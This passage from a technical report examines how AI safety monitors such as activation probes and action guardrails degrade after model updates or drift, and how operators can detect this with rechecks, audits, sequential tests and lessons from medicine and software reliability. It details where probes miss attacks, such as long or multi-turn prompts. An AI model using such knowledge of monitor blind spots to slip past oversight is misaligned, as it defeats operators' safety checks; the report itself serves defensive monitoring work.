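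Moving a probe to an entirely different model worked less consistently. When Bakker and Louizos applied a probe that predicted whether a model would solve a mathematics problem to GPT-OSS-20B, its AUROC was only 52, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS-20B reached about 79, so the model did contain information that the transferred probe missed. Detection at a fixed false-positive rate also fell more than AUROC. In one safety test, moving the probe lowered AUROC from 99.8 to 89.0, while the share of cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate fell from 99.5% to 76.0%. They did not test a frozen threshold. A probe that transfers well may need retraining less often, but it still needs the same recheck after a model update.

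### Longer inputs

A new version may also accept inputs that the old one could not. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, takes up to 131,072 tokens, compared with 8,192 for Llama-3-8B. A recheck that uses only stored short prompts can't show how a probe will perform on longer prompts.

Kramár and colleagues trained an attention probe on short prompts, and it missed 88% of attacks in very long ones. The table compares four other probes from the same tests. The first three were also trained only on shorter prompts.

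| Probe | Attacks missed in short prompts | Attacks missed in long prompts | False positives on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest of many 10-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The simplest probe fails because it averages over the whole prompt. If the harmful request takes up 1,000 of 900,000 tokens, it contributes only about 0.1% of the average. Taking the highest value from any part of the prompt avoids this dilution, but the longer the prompt, the more likely it is that a harmless passage will score high by accident. As a result, the moving-average probe misses few attacks but wrongly flags more than one in eight harmless long prompts.

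Kramár and colleagues chose the probe with 10-token windows for further work. It weights the tokens in each window by importance and uses the highest window score. It performed nearly as well as the probe trained on long prompts and took a small fraction of the compute to train. But it missed 26% of attacks spread over several conversation turns, so a recheck should cover multi-turn conversations as well as long prompts.

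### Rechecking after each update

These findings suggest the following recheck, both for planned releases and for unannounced changes that tests of the model reveal.

1. Keep several thousand harmless prompts from recent traffic and several hundred labelled harmful ones. Include long prompts, conversations, and harmless prompts that sound dangerous.
2. Run them all through the new version in the format the live system will use, including its system prompt.
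3. Count the harmless prompts that reach the old threshold, both overall and for each type of prompt.
4. Count the harmful prompts that fall below the threshold.
5. If the false-positive rate is off target, re-set the threshold on the harmless prompts and count the missed dangers again.
6. If the probe still misses too many, realign or retrain it and re-set the threshold once more. Then test it on prompts that played no part in the repair.

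With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the check needs many harmless prompts because only a few will be flagged. A probe still at that rate flags about 10 of 1,000 prompts, and chance alone often changes this count by three or more. With 10,000 prompts, it flags about 100, give or take 10, so a rise to 1.5%, or about 150 flags, would stand out.

Counting errors separately for each type of prompt can reveal damage that is not visible in the total. After the update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, the overall false-positive rate of Shire and Kim's probe rose by only about a sixth, but the probe flagged safe prompts that sound dangerous 2.2 times as often. That could be a serious problem for a company whose users ask about medicines or computer security.

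Harmless prompts can't show how many harmful prompts a probe misses, so measuring that requires labelled harmful examples. Suppose that in the earlier example an update lowers the average score of harmful prompts from 3 to 2 and doesn't change the scores of harmless ones. The false-positive rate stays at 1%, but the share of harmful prompts caught falls from 75% to 37%. A similar but much smaller drop happened between Qwen2 and Qwen2.5, where detection fell from 74.3% to 69.7% while the false-positive rate hardly changed.

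With 400 such examples, a measured detection rate of 75% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points. This sample is large enough to catch a fall like the one with Mistral v0.2, but a fall of four or five points could be chance if the operator used different examples before and after the update. Using the same examples for both versions makes the comparison more precise, because only the examples whose verdict changes affect the result.

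An operator with many probes may not have enough labelled examples to test them all at once. Duan trained a model to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available beforehand, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. If the operator could recheck only 30% of the probes, following this ranking would find up to 38 percentage points more of the large accuracy drops than simpler methods would. Duan recommends using the ranking only to decide which probes to test first, because predicting that a probe will survive an update is not evidence that it did.

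## Detecting harmful drift when correct answers are few or late

After a model update, an operator can recheck a monitor on stored cases with known answers. But if users, websites or the meaning of a danger sign have changed, those cases may no longer resemble live traffic. Someone then has to label recent cases by establishing the correct answer for each, such as whether a forecast came true or whether an action the monitor allowed was dangerous. According to the position paper *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), labels for deployed models are often late, costly or missing.

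### The price of checking only a sample

The 29-minute delay calculated for the guardrail assumed that its operator learns the outcome of every forecast. Suppose staff can verify only 1% of forecasts, chosen at random. That gives 1,000 checks a day, so one false alarm per 100 days is one per 100,000 checks. The first-order delay is then ln(100,000) ÷ 0.0081, or about 1,425 checks. This is fewer than before, because a detector that makes fewer checks has fewer chances to raise a false alarm, but collecting them takes 34 hours.

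| Forecasts verified | Checks per day | Delay in checks | Delay in time | Extra dangerous actions before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100,000 | 1,995 | 29 minutes | 0.06 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 1,710 | 4 hours | 0.5 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1,425 | 34 hours | 4.3 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1,140 | 11 days | 34 |

To detect harmful drift within the six hours allowed, staff would have to verify about 6,650 forecasts a day, or one in 15. At a minute each, this would take 14 people a full working day.

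The sample has to be random. If staff verify only the forecasts that users complain about, the measured miss rate will rise and fall with users' willingness to complain.

### When labels come late

If every label arrives a week late, the detector receives the same sequence of correct and incorrect forecasts a week later, so the alarm also comes a week later. A better detector can't remove that week, but it can shorten the rest of the delay. With 1% of forecasts verified, the late labels increase the total delay from 34 hours to about eight and a half days, during which about 25 extra dangerous actions get through.

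In some fields, correct answers take much longer than a week to arrive. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, gives typical delays of days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) tests an alarm set to go off when a classifier's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are correct, falls by more than 5%. The alarm went off soon after the damage began when correct answers arrived instantly, but it never went off before the simulation ended when they were delayed by months or years, as is realistic for mental-health outcomes.

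Failures often come to light sooner than successes because, for example, customers report fraudulent payments but not genuine ones. The newest labels then exaggerate the error rate. The operator can avoid this by counting each forecast only when it reaches a fixed age, such as one week. Sorting labels by forecast date also keeps errors made before a repair from counting against the repaired guardrail.

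### Testing whether the error rate has risen

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, designed a test that ignores changes in the data unless they raise the error rate by more than a chosen tolerance. It has three steps:

1. Measure the error rate on labelled cases from before deployment and calculate an upper confidence limit, U, for the true rate.
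2. After each new labelled case, calculate a lower confidence limit, L, for the average error rate since monitoring began.
3. Raise an alarm if L exceeds U plus the tolerance.

An ordinary confidence limit would not work in the second step, because it would be recalculated after every case, and each recalculation adds another chance of a false alarm. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, an ordinary limit set for a 10% false alarm rate soon exceeded that rate under continuous monitoring. They instead use limits that hold at all times simultaneously, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level. The test assumes that the errors are independent and bounded, but it assumes nothing about how the data change.

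They tested it on a network that reads handwritten digits, treating a 10-point rise in the error rate as harmful. The only distortion that was consistently harmful was moving the digits to one side, which is arguably the mildest to a human reader. A detector that responded to any change in the images would also have raised alarms about the harmless distortions.

The guardrail's operator would have to adapt the test in two ways. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, with 1,000 labelled cases from before deployment, U was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured rate. A margin that large would hide most of the guardrail's three-point rise. The operator can instead compare L directly with 5%, the miss rate it has already stated is acceptable.

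The second problem is that L refers to an average over the whole monitoring period. If a guardrail has a 5% miss rate for 100 days, then goes stale and the rate rises to 8%, the average takes another 50 days to reach 6%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm as soon as any of these tests does. If each test has a false-alarm probability of at most δ, the average interval between false alarms is at least 1/δ, by a result of Lorden's. However, the computing time grows with the square of the number of observations. An e-detector gives the same kind of guarantee with a simple running total.

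### Letting another model do some of the checking

A language model can label far more cases than staff can, but it makes mistakes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a few true labels to correct many machine-made ones.

Suppose an AI reviewer judges all of the guardrail's forecasts in a day and finds that 7% missed. Staff check a random 1,000 of them and find that 7.5% missed, but the reviewer had counted only 6% of the same 1,000 as misses. The reviewer understates the rate by about 1.5 points, so the corrected estimate is 8.5%. This estimate is right on average however bad the reviewer is, so the limit on false alarms still holds. A good reviewer makes the estimate more precise. If the reviewer disagrees with staff on 2% of forecasts, staff need to check only about 40% as many cases as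 they would without the reviewer to get the same precision.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a small language model that began to receive harder questions. At each step they had one true label and 15 unlabelled answers. The test with true labels alone raised its alarm about 250 steps after the error rate passed the allowed level. Adding machine-made labels cut the delay to about 220 steps, and to about 170 when the labels came from GPT-4.1, the strongest model they tried. In a test on images, a monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the period they studied.

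*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that needs no labels after deployment. A second model is trained to predict the size of the first model's error from the input alone. This can work because many models are weak on recognizable groups of inputs. In the paper's example, an image classifier does badly on men with blond hair, so a rise in the share of such pictures signals more errors even if nobody checks the classifier's answers.

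The second model doesn't have to predict errors accurately. Using labelled data from before deployment, Amoukou and colleagues choose a cut-off on its predictions so that at most 20% of the cases above it have small errors. After deployment, they track the share of cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm when that share has clearly increased. On more than 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On American census data, with natural differences between states and years, it detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 2% of its alarms were false. A simpler version that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1% of the harmful census shifts.

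The guarantee against false alarms depends on the assumption that cases with small errors do not land above the cut-off more often than they did before deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found this held only about half the time. When it failed, the excess was often below one percentage point, which they consider negligible. But for the guardrail, one point would be a third of the rise the operator wants to detect, and even a much smaller excess would eventually trigger a detector that adds up evidence.

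### What unlabelled data cannot show

No method that uses only unlabelled data can detect every harmful change. In the earlier example, the end of the contractor's contract changed only the correct verdict on sharing files. The unlabelled data have the same distribution before and after the change, so the KL divergence between the two distributions is zero and the lower bound on detection delay is infinite.

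In *Keeping Medical AI Healthy*, Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) give a similar example from medicine, in which new clinical guidelines change the diagnosis for the same patient data. They distinguish this from covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, as when a model trained on elderly patients is used on younger ones.

Solozobov tested a combination of label-free indicators on about 590,000 card transactions. It detected every change that affected the inputs, but no change that affected only which transactions were fraudulent. Solozobov points out that fraudsters try to cause this second kind of change by making new kinds of fraud resemble ordinary payments. Attackers who study a guardrail have the same incentive to make their attacks resemble ordinary inputs.

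One popular method estimates accuracy from the probabilities a model assigns to its own answers. Solozobov warns that this method usually overestimates accuracy after the correct answers change, because the probabilities no longer match reality. False alarms are also common. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), measures of input drift correlate only weakly with losses in performance, so an operator who relies on them will investigate many harmless changes.

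Labels reveal a change of meaning only if the labelers know about the change. A reviewer working from an old list of approved contractors would confirm the guardrail's outdated verdict.

### Conformal test martingales

A conformal test martingale is a way of betting that the data have changed. It uses only the ranks of the errors, so it needs no formula for their usual distribution.

The operator first scores each case by how badly the prediction fitted the outcome, for example by the size of the forecast error. The operator then computes a p-value for each new score, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If four of 99 earlier scores are larger than the new one and the other 95 are smaller, the p-value is a random number between 0.04 and 0.05.

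If nothing has changed, the new score is equally likely to have any rank, so the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If errors have grown, small p-values become more common. A gambler who starts with one unit can bet on this by multiplying the total at each step by

1 + ε(p − 0.5),

where ε is −1 for a bet on small p-values, 1 for a bet on large ones, and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.045 multiplies the total by 1.455, and one of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is exactly 1, and a total with this property is called a martingale. The probability that it ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%. Thirteen p-values of 0.045 in a row would take it there.

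In practice, the gambler divides the money among the three bets and moves it between them over time. To limit how often false alarms occur, an operator can combine the bets with the Shiryaev–Roberts rule.

This generality reduces sensitivity when the score is only right or wrong. A miss gives a p-value below 0.05, but the bet grows almost as much after a p-value of 0.1, which comes from a correct forecast. For the guardrail's rise from 5% to 8%, bets of this form capture at most about a sixth of the available information, so detection would take at least about six times as long. A graded score, such as the probability that the guardrail gave to what happened, could recover some of the lost sensitivity.

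### Adapting to harmless changes

An ordinary conformal test martingale raises an alarm at any lasting change in the scores, including an improvement. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) modifies it to tolerate mild changes in the inputs by giving more weight to earlier cases that resemble the current inputs. If complex websites grow from 20% of the guardrail's traffic to 50%, each earlier error on a complex site counts 2.5 times and each earlier error on a simple site counts 0.625 times, so the comparison matches the new mixture.

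WATCH learns these weights by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. A second martingale, which looks only at the inputs, determines when to start. Together the two martingales help to identify the cause:

| Martingale for inputs | Weighted martingale for errors | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | No alarm | Mild change in the inputs |
| Rises | Alarm | Inputs too unfamiliar for reweighting to work |
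| Stays low | Alarm | Change in the correct answers for the same inputs |

Prinster and colleagues tested detection speed on three tabular datasets on medical spending, bicycle hire and superconducting materials. They changed the correct answers at a known moment and counted the observations from then until the alarm. The first two methods below limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%, and the last two have a false-alarm interval of 20,000 observations.

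| Data | Weighted martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test | Martingale with Shiryaev–Roberts | Podkopaev and Ramdas's repeated tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

The martingale was three to five times as fast as the single test, but it was only slightly faster than the repeated tests on medical spending and no faster on bicycle hire. Weighted and unweighted martingales were about equally fast, so the benefit of weighting is that it avoids needless alarms. When the medical data shifted towards younger, better-educated patients, the predictions stayed as reliable as before, and only the unweighted martingale raised an alarm. On mildly corrupted images, weighting cut unnecessary alarms to about a third but slightly increased missed alarms.

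These results assume that the true answer arrives immediately after each prediction. With late labels, WATCH would be late as well.

A more serious problem for a guardrail is that WATCH can treat a rise in misses as harmless when it comes from a change in the mix of inputs. Suppose the guardrail misses 2% of forecasts on simple sites and 17% on complex ones. Its overall miss rate is 5% if 20% of sites are complex, and 9.5% if half are. The weighted martingale would not raise an alarm over this increase, because the miss rate on each kind of site is unchanged. In Prinster and colleagues' tests, the system could respond to harder inputs by giving a wider range of possible answers, which kept the true answer inside the range about 90% of the time. A guardrail that must allow or block an action cannot do this. WATCH could help its operator find the cause of a rise in misses, but the alarm should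 depend on the overall miss rate.

The guarantee against false alarms also needed a correction. Prinster and colleagues originally stated that the weighted p-values are independent for any data distribution. While revising the paper with help from Claude Opus 5, they found a counterexample with three observations, in which a gambler can expect to gain 8.3% on a bet even though nothing has changed. The corrected theorem requires that the next observation not depend on the order of the earlier ones. They note that this condition holds for the input shifts they tested. It could fail for AI agents that retry an action right after an error.

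### When dangers are rare

Forecast misses are fairly common, but an operator may care most about the miss rate on dangerous actions. Suppose the guardrail checks 100,000 actions a day, 10 of which are dangerous, and its miss rate on those 10 rises from 5% to 10%. On average, it used to miss one dangerous action every two days and now misses one a day.

Even a single before-and-after comparison needs about 150 dangerous actions to have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. Finding that many by random audit means reviewing 1.5 million actions, which takes about four years at 1,000 reviews a day. A running detector with one false alarm per 100 days needs about 330 dangerous actions. Even if staff reviewed every action, finding these would take 33 days and 3.3 million reviews, and about 17 extra dangerous actions would get through.

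Reviewing only the blocked actions takes much less work but hardly helps detect harmful drift. The number of dangerous actions caught falls from 9.5 a day to 9, a drop that would be hard to distinguish from normal daily variation.

Audits can find more missed dangers if they concentrate on doubtful cases. Suppose 1,000 allowed actions a day have risk scores just below the blocking threshold, and these include 80% of the missed dangers. Each day, staff review half of these actions, plus 500 chosen at random from the other 99,000. While the guardrail is up to date, this audit finds a missed danger about every five days, whereas 1,000 random reviews a day would find one about every 200 days. If the rate of missed dangers then doubles, and the doubling affects the doubtful cases as much as the rest, staff could notice it in about five weeks instead of four years.

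The results then need to be corrected for selection by weighting each reviewed case by the number of cases it represents, which is one divided by its probability of being chosen. A missed danger among the doubtful cases counts as 2, and one among the others as 198. Without this correction, missed dangers would seem about 40 times as common as they are. Their apparent rate would also change whenever staff changed the share of doubtful cases they reviewed, which could cause a false drift alarm.

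Reviewing mainly the cases the guardrail scores as uncertain is risky, because the guardrail may start giving harmful actions low risk scores. This audit would find a miss among low-scoring actions only about every 200 days, even after the miss rate had doubled. Choosing cases that a second model scores as uncertain, or that fall into fixed categories such as payments and deletions, makes the audit less dependent on the guardrail's own scores. Some reviews should still be random, so that every action has a known chance of being checked.

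### Planting cases with known answers

An operator can test the guardrail with invented dangers instead of waiting for real ones. Staff send the guardrail a proposed action they know is dangerous, in the same form as live traffic, and the software discards the action whatever the verdict. The label is available immediately, and the operator decides how many test cases to send. At 100 cases an hour, detecting a rise in the miss rate from 5% to 10% would take about 600 cases, or six hours, with one false alarm per 100 days.

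The cases have to differ from each other. Sending the same 100 actions every hour mostly repeats the same verdicts, so 600 results would contain little more evidence than the first 100.

Planted cases also go out of date. If staff wrote them for last year's version of a website, a guardrail whose world model is equally old may pass every one. Staff therefore need to build new cases from current pages, confirm that the dangerous outcome occurs in an up-to-date copy of the site, and revise the correct answers whenever a policy or contract changes.

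Even new planted cases test only for dangers that staff thought of, so a new kind of attack could get past the guardrail without changing its score on those cases. Random audits and incident reports can supply the missing examples. Once staff find one real miss, they can write dozens of variations on it and test the guardrail on them every hour.

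## What hospitals, software operators and process plants have learned

Other industries have managed drifting systems and unwanted alarms for years. Some of their practices would suit the operator of an AI safety monitor, but others depend on conditions that AI operators rarely have.

### Medical devices after release

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before companies may sell them. It had authorized 1,016 AI-enabled devices by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues, and more than 1,600 by December 2026, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026).

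FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) listed reasons an AI-enabled medical device can get worse after release, including new clinical practices, different patients and changes in how staff use it. The agency noted that makers mostly rely on retrospective tests and static benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked hospitals and makers what should trigger a closer assessment and how to divide the checking between experts and software. It did not propose a maximum detection delay or a tolerable rate of false alarms, so an AI operator can't take those numbers from the request.

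Some companies replied that the existing rules were enough, and RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* describes their case for relying on quality-system controls such as customer feedback and complaint handling. Complaints would be a poor main signal for a safety monitor, because users notice when a guardrail blocks harmless work but may never learn that it let something dangerous through. Complaints can also be slow when the symptoms are visible. During the 2025 faults in Claude, they took 24 days to rise sharply.

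The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 goes further and recommends that makers have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. It was still a draft in October 2026, when Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it was a priority for the coming fiscal year.

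An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 on generative AI addresses the problems closest to those of AI safety monitors. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists three kinds of checking that the agency is considering: repeating benchmarks periodically, having clinicians review a sample of outputs, and monitoring for drift. The close equivalents for an AI operator are stored test cases, random audits and a running detector. The agency also asked how device makers should detect changes to a foundation model that another company supplies. One idea is for the model's developer to describe the model in a confidential file with the FDA, which device makers could then refer to. Such a file would help with review before release, but a device maker would still need tests to find out whether the model now producing its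 outputs is the one described in the file.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the present rules require makers to verify a device again when they change its design, but a generative AI device can drift without any distinct change. An operator who rechecks a guardrail only when a new version comes out can miss drift for the same reason.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts it will, because in her experience the agency has been reluctant to make that trade. That would be risky for a safety monitor too, because a change detector can't reveal a guardrail that was poor from the start. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance, and it leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. It drew more than 500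 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety nonprofit, announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI-enabled devices perform in practice. Yesil writes that the project will analyse 12 months of data with participating hospitals and publish dashboards and evaluation reports. ECRI is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results will not be available for some time.

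Pooling data could help AI operators a great deal because dangerous actions are rare. In the earlier example with ten dangerous actions a day, a detector needed 33 days to detect a doubled miss rate. If ten operators of the same guardrail pooled their cases, they would see 100 dangerous actions a day. To keep false alarms 100 days apart, the detector would then need about 445 cases instead of 330 to detect the change, but the operators would collect them in only four and a half days. This works only if the guardrail goes stale for all ten at about the same time. A change that affects one operator's websites would be harder to see in the pooled data than in that operator's own.

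### A sepsis alert in the pandemic

*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a failure at the University of Michigan's hospital, which used a model made by the software company Epic to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, soon after Covid-19 reached the hospital, the model was raising so many false alerts that the hospital's clinical AI committee took it out of use. The pandemic had changed the hospital's patients, which changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis that the model had learned.

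Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) measured the effect more widely in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*. They compared the three weeks before each hospital's first Covid-19 case with the three weeks after. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, so alerts per patient rose about 2.2-fold.

A change of this size is easy to detect. If one patient in ten normally triggers an alert and the share rises 2.2-fold, CUSUM detects the rise after about 150 patients when set to give one false alarm per 10,000 patients. The change is harder to interpret, because some Covid-19 patients really were deteriorating in the way the model was meant to catch, and no one could tell from the count alone how many of the extra alerts were wrong.

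Staff at Michigan could also notice the failure more easily because every spurious alert interrupted someone, whereas a stale monitor that has stopped raising alerts gives no such warning.

Slower declines can be even harder to notice. Guan and colleagues cite a study of seven models that predicted acute kidney injury over nine years. The models kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before, but the probabilities they gave drifted away from the true rates. The reviewers illustrate the cause with a sepsis model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients develop the condition. In a hospital where 20% do, the model may underestimate the risk, even if it ranks the patients correctly. As with Shire and Kim's activation probes, a stable ranking doesn't show that a fixed threshold is still reliable.

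Hospitals can gather evidence from the corrections doctors make to AI output, and AI operators could do something similar. At the University of California, San Francisco, Zhou and colleagues monitored both AI-written notes and doctors' edits to them. They found that doctors restructured the notes less often after the vendor's update. The edits required no extra work from doctors, who have to correct the notes anyway. For a guardrail, the nearest equivalents are users overriding a block or undoing what an agent did. However, overrides mostly reveal false positives, and few users will undo a harm they haven't noticed.

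### Approving repairs in advance

Medical regulators have also dealt with how slowly an approved device can be changed after a problem is detected. A maker that wants to retrain its model may have to apply to the FDA again. Under a predetermined change control plan, the agency reviews certain future changes together with the original device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into the planned changes, the method for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits. The method covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and the update procedure. The agency issued an updated version in August 2025.

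A change that follows the plan needs no new application as long as the device remains safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Approving changes in advance also suits AI monitors well. If three departments must meet to reset a threshold, that could easily take longer than the eight hours the operator is willing to run a stale guardrail. The departments can instead agree beforehand which repairs staff may make, which test cases the repaired guardrail must pass, and what score it needs. Such a plan covers only foreseen changes and does not help staff detect unforeseen ones.

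### Alerts based on an error budget

Software companies usually tolerate a certain number of failures and alert their engineers when a service is using up that allowance too quickly. Google's *Site Reliability Workbook* (2018) explains the method. Suppose a service promises that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is its error budget. The burn rate is the actual error rate divided by the allowed one, so at a burn rate of 1 the budget lasts exactly 30 days. The workbook recommends these limits as a starting point:

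| Response | Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used when the alert fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page an engineer at once | 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% |
| Page an engineer at once | 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% |
| Open a ticket | 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% |

An alert fires only if the burn rate is above the limit in both windows. The long window prevents alerts about brief disturbances, and the short one ends the alert soon after the problem is over. If the service had no errors beforehand, the detection time is

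(allowed error rate ÷ actual error rate) × burn-rate limit × long window.

For this service, a complete outage triggers a page after 52 seconds, and a 10% error rate triggers one after about nine minutes. At a 1% error rate, the one-hour alert never fires, and the six-hour alert fires after 3.6 hours. At 0.2%, neither alert fires, and the only warning is a ticket after a day and a half.

Copying these limits would not work for the guardrail, because even a fresh guardrail misses 5% of its forecasts, while a healthy website makes almost no errors. If the operator set the allowance at 6% and kept Google's burn rates, the first alert would require a miss rate of 86% and the second 36%. A rise from 5% to 8% would trigger only the ticket, and only after 24 hours. By then, about three extra dangerous actions would have got through, and the operator's limit is one.

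Most of this delay comes from the limits, not the windows. A one-hour window contains about 4,170 of the guardrail's forecasts. If misses are independent, a limit of 6.5% should keep false alarms more than 100 days apart. The window would detect the rise to 8% in about 30 minutes, while an exactly calibrated CUSUM takes about 18. For a rise to 20%, the window takes six minutes and CUSUM under four. An engineer who already has software for windowed alerts could therefore reasonably keep it, provided someone sets the limit from the guardrail's own record.

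The more valuable idea is to match the urgency of an alert to how fast harm accumulates. The operator tolerates one extra dangerous action. A guardrail whose miss rate has risen to 8% reaches that limit in eight hours, so the alert should wake somebody. At 5.3%, reaching it takes more than three days, so a ticket is enough.

Error budgets work badly when there is little traffic. If a service gets ten requests an hour, one failure raises the hourly error rate to 10%, which is 100 times an allowance of 0.1%. Dangerous actions are about as rare, so an alert based on them alone would go off after a single miss. One remedy in the workbook is to send artificial requests, which is similar to testing a monitor with planted actions already known to be dangerous.

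### Drift scores without a false-alarm rate

Companies that run many machine-learning models often can't count errors because they don't learn the correct answers in time. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues reviewed 136 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), including 36 non-academic ones such as blogs and white papers. They explain that companies use drift in a model's inputs or predictions as a stand-in for its performance. They also found few monitoring tools that were both automated and easy to adapt.

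A change in input statistics is weak evidence that a model has gone out of date. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, gives the example of a website whose model predicts which customers will leave. An alert shows that younger users are visiting fewer pages. An advertising campaign may have brought in older customers, which is harmless. A competitor's sale may have changed how younger users behave, in which case the model needs retraining. Or a change in the data format may have corrupted the input, in which case the model itself is fine. The statistic is the same in each case, so engineers need other records, such as the campaign calendar and the error logs, to identify the cause.

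For a guardrail, the equivalent records would include the dates of model releases, website redesigns, policy changes and new customers. Keeping them in one place takes little effort, and the practice needs no adjustment for guardrails. According to Leest and colleagues, engineers often choose alert rules by personal judgement and record them only in chat messages or private notes. They add that poorly chosen thresholds and oversensitive tests lead to alert fatigue, in which staff get so many alerts that they stop taking them seriously.

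AlerTiger, a more systematic approach that LinkedIn's engineers described in 2023, collects statistics on each model's inputs and output scores, uses a neural network to find anomalies in them over time, filters the results and alerts the team responsible. By then it had been monitoring most of LinkedIn's production models for over a year, and fixing faults it found had improved business results. Its developers had few labels, and engineers replaced the models so often that each had only a short history. Both problems are familiar in AI safety. Sharing a detector between models can partly make up for the short histories, but a new model still needs some baseline of its own because healthy models differ from each other, as Wang's training runs showed.

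One common drift score is the population stability index (PSI), which banks have long used to check credit-scoring models. An analyst sorts the old and new data into the same bins, often ten, and calculates

PSI = the sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share).

This is the sum of the KL divergences from old to new and from new to old. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no important change and one above 0.25 means a large change.

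These fixed limits take no account of the amount of data. Even if nothing has changed, random variation makes the new shares differ from the old ones, and it does so more in small samples. With ten equal bins and a very large baseline, the PSI multiplied by the number of new items approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with nine degrees of freedom. That gives the following false-alarm rates for a limit of 0.1:

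| New items in each comparison | Comparisons that give a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 100 | 35%, or about 1 in 3 |
| 200 | 1.8%, or about 1 in 56 |
| 500 | About 1 in 9 million |

The same limit therefore produces constant false alarms for one customer and none for another. The number of false alarms per year also depends on whether the analyst runs the comparison hourly or monthly.

A large sample doesn't solve the problem, because the limit may then be far too high. When the guardrail's miss rate rises from 5% to 8%, the PSI of its correct and missed forecasts is only 0.015, and more data won't bring it up to the limit of 0.1. A dashboard would keep showing the guardrail as stable while dangerous actions got through 60% more often. Operators can still use the PSI if they calibrate its limit on their own records, or use CUSUM to add up its excess over the normal average.

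### How extra rules multiply false alarms

The usual Shewhart chart raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average. To catch smaller shifts, engineers at Western Electric, an American telephone manufacturer, added rules in the 1950s that flag suspicious patterns within those limits. Champ and Woodall (1987) calculated the effect of these rules in *Exact Results for Shewhart Control Charts with Supplementary Runs Rules*, assuming independent, normally distributed measurements.

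| Rules in use | Average measurements between false alarms |
|---|---|
| One point beyond 3 standard deviations | 370 |
| The first rule, plus two of three points beyond 2 on the same side | 225 |
| The first rule, plus four of five points beyond 1 on the same side | 166 |
| The first rule, plus eight points in a row on the same side | 153 |
| All four rules | 92 |

Each extra rule seems reasonable by itself, but together they make false alarms four times as frequent. If an operator plots the guardrail's miss rate every hour, the time between false alarms falls from about 15 days to less than four.

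The rules do speed up detection. When the average shifts by one standard deviation, the basic chart takes about 44 measurements to detect the change, and the chart with all four rules takes about nine. CUSUM offers a better trade-off between speed and false alarms. When set to detect shifts in both directions, with an allowance of 0.5 and a threshold of 4, it detects the same shift in about eight measurements and raises a false alarm only once every 168.

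AI operators are likely to repeat the factories' mistake, because dashboards make it easy to add rules. Someone who has just missed a problem adds a rule that would have caught it, and nobody recalculates the average time between false alarms. Operators can avoid this by testing all the rules together on normal data and counting an alarm whenever any of them fires. If there are too many alarms, replacing several rules with one CUSUM will usually help more than making each rule slightly less sensitive.

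### How many alarms a person can handle

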